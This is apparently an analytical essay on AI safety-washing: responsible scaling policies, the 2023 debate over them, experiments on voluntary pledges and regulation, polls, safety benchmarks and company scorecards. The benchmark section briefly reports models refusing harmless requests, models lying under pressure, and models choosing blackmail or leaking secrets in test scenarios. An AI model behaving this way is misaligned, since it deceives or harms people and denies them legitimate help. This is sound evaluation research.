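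The original documents do support the critics on a different point. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as level 2 and described the level 2 measures as its current standards, which overlapped heavily with its earlier White House commitments. At release, the policy therefore required little change in how Anthropic ran its existing products. Anthropic also wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. Under the policy's text, continued scaling is the default and a pause is the exception.

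A safety framework that permits most deployments can still constrain some. Anthropic promised to red-team level 3 models and to withhold any in which expert attackers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It also ruled out using the danger of rivals' models as a reason to move its own to a lower level. Whether such promises ever stop a deployment depends on what a company does when a model nears the threshold, and on whether the company has moved the threshold by then. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

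Developers write these policies themselves, though with some outside help. Anthropic credited the basic idea to ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and took substantial advice from it. In 2023 few people outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so the fact that developers wrote the first versions proves less than critics sometimes imply. It matters more who can change the policies, and Anthropic's board could change its policy after consulting the company's Long Term Benefit Trust. Comparisons with cars and aircraft are too favourable to AI developers on this point, because manufacturers in those industries test their products against standards that governments set.

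### From company policy to legal standard

The claim that regulators adopt what companies have built draws mostly on the American sociologist Lauren Edelman's study of how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left fairly unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and personnel professionals spread these from firm to firm as the sensible response. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up supplying its content.

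Two Supreme Court decisions in 1998 illustrate the process. In some cases of harassment by a supervisor, the court allowed an employer to defend itself by showing both that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer. A complaints procedure thus became a large part of a legal defence. An employee who kept quiet because she expected the procedure to fail, or to get her fired, could lose her case.

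Edelman's mechanism differs from regulatory capture because no company has to intend it. Judges and officials may defer to a procedure simply because it is familiar and looks like what a responsible firm would do. This deference would therefore fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, even if it harmed the public as much. Something similar may have happened in privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues summarise work by Ari Waldman, who found that technology companies produced many documents and procedures but kept privacy staff away from product decisions, and that privacy protection was weak as a result.

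AI companies have offered their policies for adoption. Anthropic hoped that its policy would inspire policymakers, and its chief executive discussed it at the British summit in November 2023, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was "heartened" that the British government had advocated a similar approach. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic wanted risk governance to be "exportable". None of this is sinister, since a company that believed in its policy would want others to copy it.

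Edelman's account may also apply poorly to AI, because it depends on a vague law and deferential judges. A legislature that refers to company frameworks can specify what they must contain, require outside audits or punish false statements, and a court can look at results. If a law does these things, company practice is only its starting point. Whether current laws do them depends on their wording and enforcement.

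Yew and Judge think that safety work can affect law even before there is a statute to interpret. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished two ways of reducing the burden of the law, which are avoiding a rule and getting it changed. Wu saw computer code as a way to avoid rules and lobbying as the main way to change them. Yew and Judge add that technology can also help to change rules, and they give model evaluations as one example. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

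Yew and Judge's evidence is that companies describe evaluations differently when the subject is legislation. In its safety framework, Anthropic says evaluations provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". When discussing legislation, both companies stress how young the science is. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent". In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough to justify relying on voluntary policies, but immature enough that governments should fund more research before they make rules. The research then makes the tests look more rigorous.

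The two descriptions are not strictly contradictory. A test might be good enough to show that today's model is nowhere near able to design a weapon, yet be unsuitable for a statute because next year's models will need a different test. Amodei's wording targeted prescriptive rules and left room for others. But if the tests are too unreliable for law, they are also a weak basis for deciding to release a model, and a company that took its own doubts seriously would leave a wide safety margin. Legislators can also make developers liable for harm, or require them to publish their results, without deciding which tests are best.

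Yew and Judge's claim is about a second use that the techniques can have. They say they are not arguing that the techniques are ineffective, or even that companies necessarily describe them wrongly. The quotations show that companies talked in both ways, but not that any legislator voted differently because of it.

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

The most useful debate about company safety policies took place in autumn 2023. The participants agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe and that governments would have to regulate it, but they disagreed about whether the policies would bring that regulation closer.

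Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued that responsible scaling policies did risk management the wrong way round. Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, then systematically identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood, and reduce the risk until it meets the target. American reactor designs, for example, must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could sustain itself in the real world, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos also objected to thresholds based on abilities. ARC Evals had given the example of a model that brings most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists in making bioweapons, and he asked whether it would be acceptable if the model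 did so for only a tenth of them.

One objection is that nobody knows how to calculate such probabilities for AI, and that an invented number might be worse than just saying "unlikely". Campos answered that nuclear engineers were in much the same position in the 1970s and improved by trying. He particularly objected to what he called the white knight clause, since every company thinks it is one of the careful ones. This early form of competitor clause lets a company continue with a dangerous system because less careful rivals would otherwise win. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. His main political worry was that policymakers would prefer these policies to real risk management because the policies appeared to require no trade-off between safety and progress. He wanted them renamed "voluntary safety commitments", with a prominent warning that they were not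 a model for law.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, so they should campaign for companies and governments to adopt that condition as a requirement. He also argued that companies will give up possible future profits more readily than current ones, so it makes sense to get promises about future models early. Once most companies had signed up, he reasoned, governments would find it easy to impose the same rules on the rest. One supporter of a pause responded that a company which stops "until" it thinks things are safe still faces all the competitive pressure that made it hurry. On this view, developers should have to convince an outside body before they proceed.

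Hubinger also rejected the idea that political influence is a fixed stock, so that a weak measure now uses up the chance of a strong one later. He cited research finding that American presidents tend to gain influence when they win votes in Congress. The analogy is loose, because a president who passes a law has shown he can impose something on others, while a company that publishes a policy has shown only that it will accept something it wrote itself.

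Paul Christiano, whose work with ARC Evals had shaped the idea, was more guarded about what such policies could do alone. He thought a very good one, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, but explained that he was also imagining international regulation, with standards that would correctly identify more than 90 per cent of unsafe systems. He conceded that even then people could fairly object to calling a 1 per cent chance of extinction "responsible". He thought voluntary action would not be enough and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. But he expected company policies to help by informing regulators about existing practice and establishing that serious precautions can be necessary. He had mostly advocated such policies where he thought the likely alternative was less action.

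Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause AI development immediately, which would not have suited either company. Since few others agreed, he backed scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the risk could support. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, which readers can do without knowing his motives.

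He admitted that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, or copy them into law, but he thought the danger was small. If the public wants strict regulation, politicians will treat the companies' standards as a minimum and go further. If it doesn't, standards that include conditional pauses are much better than nothing. On this argument, the policies do no harm in either case. The argument holds only if public demand for regulation is the same with the policies as without them. In the forestalling model it is not, because the voluntary measure itself keeps people from campaigning. Christiano and Hubinger expected company policies to have the opposite effect and build support for stronger rules. None of them had measured the effect. A researcher could start by describing a company's safety framework to some people but not to others, and then asking both groups whether they want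 a law.

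## Experiments on whether voluntary measures weaken support for law

Researchers in environmental policy have tested directly whether voluntary measures weaken support for law, by offering people a voluntary or mild measure and then asking about a law. No published experiment appears to have done the same with an AI company's safety framework, though several come close. The environmental studies give some idea of what to expect.

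### Voluntary programmes and environmental law

The central study is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the three groups a company would have to placate to avoid a law. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists. The researchers told participants about firms' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much they still wanted the government to regulate.

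Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, as the forestalling model predicts. The results for activists and officials are more striking, because one might have expected activists to see through a small concession, and officials write and apply the rules.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A joint pledge by AI developers should therefore weaken demand for a law more than one company's policy, although the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were not the whole industry.

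A second pair of studies suggests the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* examined how support for a law changes after companies voluntarily adopt a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs. Announcements of this kind could increase support for legislation, possibly because they persuade people that the issue is a matter for regulation. The effects differed by political orientation.

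The two findings may be compatible, because the laws were different. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the firms were offering, whereas the second pair of studies concerned laws that would require the same practice from everyone. If this explains the difference, safety frameworks would raise support for a law that makes every developer publish one, and lower support for a law that lets a regulator block a release. Hubinger and Campos, who disagreed in 2023 about where company policies would lead, could then both be right. But nobody has tested this, and the studies also differed in other ways.

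### A mild policy next to a strong one

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on a related question, whether people would still choose a carbon tax if they could also have a "nudge". The nudge was a rule requiring large electricity providers to enrol customers in a green energy plan by default, while letting anyone opt out. The tax was $40 per ton of carbon.

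In the first experiment, all 201 participants read about both policies and then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, while the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Many in the second group chose the nudge without the tax, although they could have chosen both. Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the type of nudge and the order of the decisions.

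| Experiment | Would introduce the tax, no nudge on offer or tax decided first | Would introduce the tax, nudge on offer or decided first |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the cost of the tax | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge decided before the tax | 61% | 43% |
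| Same, with graduates of a policy school | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge did not reduce support for the tax, but a nudge that addressed the same problem as the tax did, so a general dislike of introducing two policies at once does not explain the effect. Support for that nudge was about the same whether or not people had considered the tax first, so the effect ran in only one direction. More than half of the policy-school graduates said they had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and the effect appeared even in this subgroup.

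The size of the effect is less certain. It fell from 15 percentage points in the first experiment to about 8 in the two repeats, where it was no longer statistically significant. Across all the environmental experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), a modest but fairly solid result.

The last experiment tested a way to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but learned that it would do little because most carbon emissions come from other sources. In that group, 72 per cent supported the tax. This information barely reduced support for the nudge, which was 79 per cent in the third group and 82 per cent among people who had heard nothing about its small effect.

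This suggests that a weak measure can exist alongside a strong one if people know how weak it is. A company that wanted its safety framework to lead to regulation could say prominently what the framework does not cover, much as Campos had asked, and this experiment suggests it would lose little goodwill by doing so. But accurate beliefs may not always be enough. Even participants who already knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to introduce it once they could have the nudge, and the correction worked when it came at the moment of decision.

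The nudge was also a government policy, unlike a company's promise, so the closer comparison in AI may be between two laws, such as one requiring developers to publish their test results and one requiring a licence before release. Climate also differs from AI in that a carbon tax raises people's bills, which gives them a reason to welcome an easier alternative, whereas few voters expect to pay for an audit of an AI company. Displacement could therefore be weaker for AI. The experiments give this idea mixed support. Stressing the cost of the tax did not increase the nudge's effect, but telling people that the revenue could reduce other taxes made the effect disappear.

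### Assurances and warnings about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the closest AI experiment, in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans read either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of government subsidies to help firms adopt AI. Reassurance about AI can therefore reduce demand for rules, at least right after people read it. However, the experiment tested claims about the technology, not company pledges about future behavior.

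In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. Different groups read different versions of the scenario, including one with safeguards and one without, and then said whether they supported the project. The version people read explained roughly 12 per cent of the variation in their answers, which is a lot for a few sentences, while whether they were researchers or members of the public explained about 1 per cent. However, the scenario is very different from an ordinary product launch, and someone can support a project with safeguards and still want a law to require them.

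Safety labels have produced less consistent results. Like a safety framework, though on a smaller scale, a label assures users that a product has met some standard. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one study found that trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another found no evidence that they did. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similarly mixed research. Seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study, and labels had no effect in another, perhaps because people did not know what the labels meant. One suggested explanation for the mixed results is that labels help only products that people do not yet trust much. In a survey covered by the same review, about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated financial advisers called certification very important in choosing one, but the mixed results suggest that such answers are a poor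 guide to how labels affect trust.

Warnings, like assurances, have had small effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, who used an AI system that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. A basic notice that the system was an AI had no measurable effect. A label disclosing its sycophancy reduced moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. A difference of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the system less than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55 per cent of the time. The labels had only a limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice. These results give little support to the claim that safety messages greatly expand individuals' use of AI.

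Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 about what kind of AI regulation they wanted. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for government regulation over company self-regulation was only about a quarter as large. It was absent in India and South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

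People cared much more about the purpose of the rules than about who would run them. If the effects are additive, people would support a self-regulation scheme that puts safety first more than a government scheme that puts innovation first. This gives companies a chance to win support for self-regulation, because a convincing safety framework would offer people what they care about most. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted technology firms supported regulation about as much as people who did not. If pledges weakened support for law mainly by building trust in companies, one would expect people who trusted firms to support regulation less.

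### The experiment that would test it

A direct test would give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same developer. One group would read only about the company and its products. A second would also read an accurate summary of its safety framework, and a third would read that summary along with the framework's limits, such as the company's power to set and change its own thresholds. A fourth could learn that all the leading developers had signed similar promises. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) uses a suitable method, in which one group reads about people doing a government task and the others read about AI doing it. All the AI versions describe the benefits of using AI, and some add a paragraph about a specific risk.

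Everyone would then say whether they would use the model, whether they supported a law requiring such frameworks, and whether they supported one that let a regulator block a release. Asking about the two laws separately would show whether frameworks raise support for the first and lower it for the second. Detecting a fall in support from 66 to 60 per cent would take about 1,000 people per group, ten times as many as in the first nudge experiment.

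Even then, the results would concern stated attitudes. People can say they support a law without voting for anyone who promises it, so a better study would also invite participants to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. Reading one text once is also a poor approximation of years of public relations, during which people hear from critics as well as companies. Effects might build up with repetition or fade within a week, and contacting the same people a few months later would help distinguish between the two. The sample should include legislators and their staff, since they decide whether a bill advances and hear far more from companies than voters do.

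### Support for regulation while pledges multiplied

Polls do not show that Americans have lost interest in regulating AI since companies began making promises. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a KPMG survey from February 2023, before the first White House commitments, in which 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought regulation necessary. Later polls asked different questions of different people, so their percentages are not comparable with that one. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a better comparison. In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less. Even among frequent users of AI, 62 per cent wanted more.

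The share of Americans who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress also rose, from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent by October 2026. That rise may matter more than the six points, since the forestalling model depends on people's willingness to campaign.

The White House Accord came days before the October polls. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey taken the week after the accord, in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. That is too soon to judge the accord's effect, and many respondents may not have heard of it.

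Many people also distrust the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults in June, asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those polled, 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This distrust should make people less likely to mistake a weak pledge for a strong one. When Navigator Research asked people to name up to three groups they trusted most to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts and 21 per cent chose AI companies. A voluntary scheme with independent auditors, which the accord promises, might therefore reassure people more than a company's own word.

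These polls do not rule out that pledges weakened support for law. During the same months, the public heard about AI agents that broke into company networks, threatened jobs and the cost of data centres. A 6-point rise in support, for example, could result from bad news that added 12 points and pledges that took away 6, or from bad news that added 6 points and pledges that had no effect. The influence can also run the other way, since companies have more reason to make pledges when the public is demanding a law.

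National polls would also miss any displacement among legislators. By October 2026, Congress had not agreed on a law to set limits on AI, although most of both parties' supporters wanted stricter rules. Weak public demand is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of a law. If pledges have helped to delay one, they may have given members of Congress a reason to wait, which only evidence about those members could show.

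## What safety benchmarks and company scorecards measure

Polls measure how much people trust AI companies. Judging whether that trust is excessive also requires measuring how safe the models and their developers are. Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and use scorecards to grade companies on their policies and conduct. Companies can quote the results in their own favour, so a misleading measure can itself become a means of safety-washing.

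### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper with the same title as Scholl's blog post, Ren, Basart and colleagues worried that a developer could train a larger model, see it do better on a "safety" test simply because it is more capable, and announce progress on safety. This can happen only if test scores rise with general capability, so they measured how closely the two are correlated.

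They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school maths, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that hard and easy tests counted equally. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then gave them the weighted sum of test scores along which the models differed most. A model's value on this sum is its capability score:

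$$s_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation across all 12 tests, because models that were good at one test tended to be good at the others.

The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

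$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical, −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The following example illustrates this with five invented models and, to keep the sums short, only two tests of general ability. The jailbreak test measures how often a model resists attempts to trick it into giving help it should refuse.

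| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 65 | 85 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 80 | 75 |

Scores on both ability tests have a standard deviation of about 14. Model C is exactly average on the knowledge test and 20 points, or 1.41 standard deviations, above average in maths. The technique always gives two positively correlated tests equal weights of 0.71, so C's capability score is 0.71 × (0 + 1.41), or 1.0.

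From weakest to strongest, the capability order is A, B, D, C, E. The truthfulness order is the same except that C and D trade places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation with capability is 90 per cent. The jailbreak resistance order is C, A, E, D, B, so the squared differences add up to 24 and the correlation is −20 per cent. A developer that replaced model A with model E could announce a 50-point gain in truthfulness without working on it, but could not count on a similar gain in jailbreak resistance, where B, the second-weakest model by capability, does best.

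Ren and colleagues got results of both kinds. In the table below, a higher score on each benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
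| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text games | −49.9% |
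| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, three parts | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. TruthfulQA therefore correlates with capability about as closely as one maths exam does with another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The paper treats correlations below 40 per cent as low, which is sensible because, with only 26 models, a benchmark unrelated to capability would, 19 times out of 20, show a correlation anywhere between about −39 and 39 per cent. The bias results and most of the jailbreak results are thus hard to distinguish from zero.

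Scores on the weapons benchmark track capability as much as TruthfulQA scores do, but in the opposite direction. Larger models look worse on it, so it is useless for safety-washing. The researchers point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Sometimes the choice of formula determines whether a calibration benchmark mostly tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, but that score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the second term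 is 0.6 × 0.4, so it scores 0.24. Another assigns 99 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. It is overconfident, but it appears much better because it scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that used only the calibration error.

### Whether a correlated property still counts

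A property can improve as models become more capable and still matter for safety. A model that suggests fewer wrong drug doses is safer to use in a hospital, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. But they argue that if larger models will be more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will not solve, and companies shouldn't present the improvement as a product of their safety work.

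I think of these as separate claims, and the one about effort is weaker.

Patients are exposed to the errors of the model in use now, even if the next one will make fewer. The claim about credit is stronger. A company that reports its truthfulness score but omits its weapons benchmark score shows the public only the result that improves with model size.

A correlation across models also doesn't explain why more capable models score better. The companies that spend most on computing power may also spend most on safety training, in which case part of the correlation would reflect real safety work. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, offer a partial check. Among 27 of them, TruthfulQA scores still had a 70 per cent correlation with capability, so safety training can't explain most of the effect on that benchmark.

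This evidence shows an opportunity for safety-washing. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as an actual instance. In half of BBQ's questions, the text plainly gives the answer. BBQ's creators included these questions as a reading test to compare with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported these scores as a safety metric. A charge of safety-washing also requires that readers drew a false conclusion from them, which nobody has tested.

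### Follow-up studies

Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

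They also asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Whether two benchmarks used another language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. The tests may still be sound, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But a company with a choice of tests can pick the one on which it does well.

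*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the view that safety is more than one quantity. Across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 77 per cent. In both studies, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore improve its refusal score by making the model less useful, and readers need the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to notice.

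Better-designed benchmarks can separate qualities that older tests mixed together. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does so by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it otherwise gives as the truth. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87 per cent) but less honest (−60 per cent).

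Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also have problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these tests. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model the records of past agent sessions and asks whether each was unsafe. About 53 per cent were. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe session and be right about 53 per cent of the time, which would give it 0.69 on R-Judge's main metric. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent.

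Another of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that wrongly flagged 96 per cent of the harmless sessions in R-Judge, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm. Its limited ability can't fully explain that result, because some other weak models got poor safety scores on the same benchmark.

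Small samples can also mislead. Across seven models, higher scores on R-Judge went with lower scores on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. More encouragingly, the same study found that models from different developers had different safety scores even when they did equally well on knowledge tests. In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, Mistral-Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 per cent. The study can't show what caused such gaps, but they are what one would expect if developers' choices matter.

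*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends, among other things, metrics that express probabilities of harm. Such metrics would bring benchmarks closer to what a regulator needs, because a score of 80 on a jailbreak test is a poor guide to how many people will get dangerous help from a product with millions of users.

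### Scoring companies on what they disclose

A benchmark can't show whether a company protects its models from theft or lets its safety staff delay a launch. Researchers have to score the company itself to find that out.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own words. For the commitment on societal risks, for instance, the four indicators were whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence for it.

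The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

That 17 per cent is also the easiest figure to misread. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for detecting insider threats has good reason to keep the details secret. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep its promises without leaving public evidence, but they argue that such prominent promises should come with proof.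 Their scores therefore measure how much a company has documented, and a low score is a reason to ask questions.

A high score isn't evidence that the commitments changed anything, because the search covered what companies had done since the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all were large companies with plenty of staff to write reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies publish an account six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently because of the commitments.

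### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores what companies have promised in writing. It rates 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

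No company scored 25 per cent or higher on stating how much risk it will accept. Most had almost nothing on finding unforeseen dangers, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and several measured their own risk relative to competitors'.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The SaferAI researchers take this as evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything. Their argument is persuasive for governance, where the combined best practices score 75 per cent and the median is 20, because steps such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor require no scientific advance. It is less persuasive for risk analysis, where the combined best practices reach only 39 per cent.

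The scoring criteria reflect a long-disputed view of risk management. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, argued in 2023 that company policies did risk management the wrong way round, and the criteria adapt a framework that he and others later proposed. Someone who thinks that nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe would mark a company down less for not giving a figure. But the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can leave out any criteria they reject and add up the rest.

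The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Frameworks matter more where a law penalises companies for violating their own, as California's now does. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise little, while SaferAI awards points for extensive, precise commitments.

### Grading by a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest coverage. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The July 2026 edition is the latest, and scores from December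 come from the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

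Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a loss of 0.03 points. If the six areas count equally, one reviewer marking one area a full letter lower would reduce the average by 0.024. The winter edition also had 35 indicators instead of 37. Larger differences, such as the gap between the top three and everyone else, are much more reliable.

An overall grade can also hide what reviewers care about most. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, and one commented that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's overall score barely changed. The best grade in existential safety, which covers keeping control of very advanced AI, was D+.

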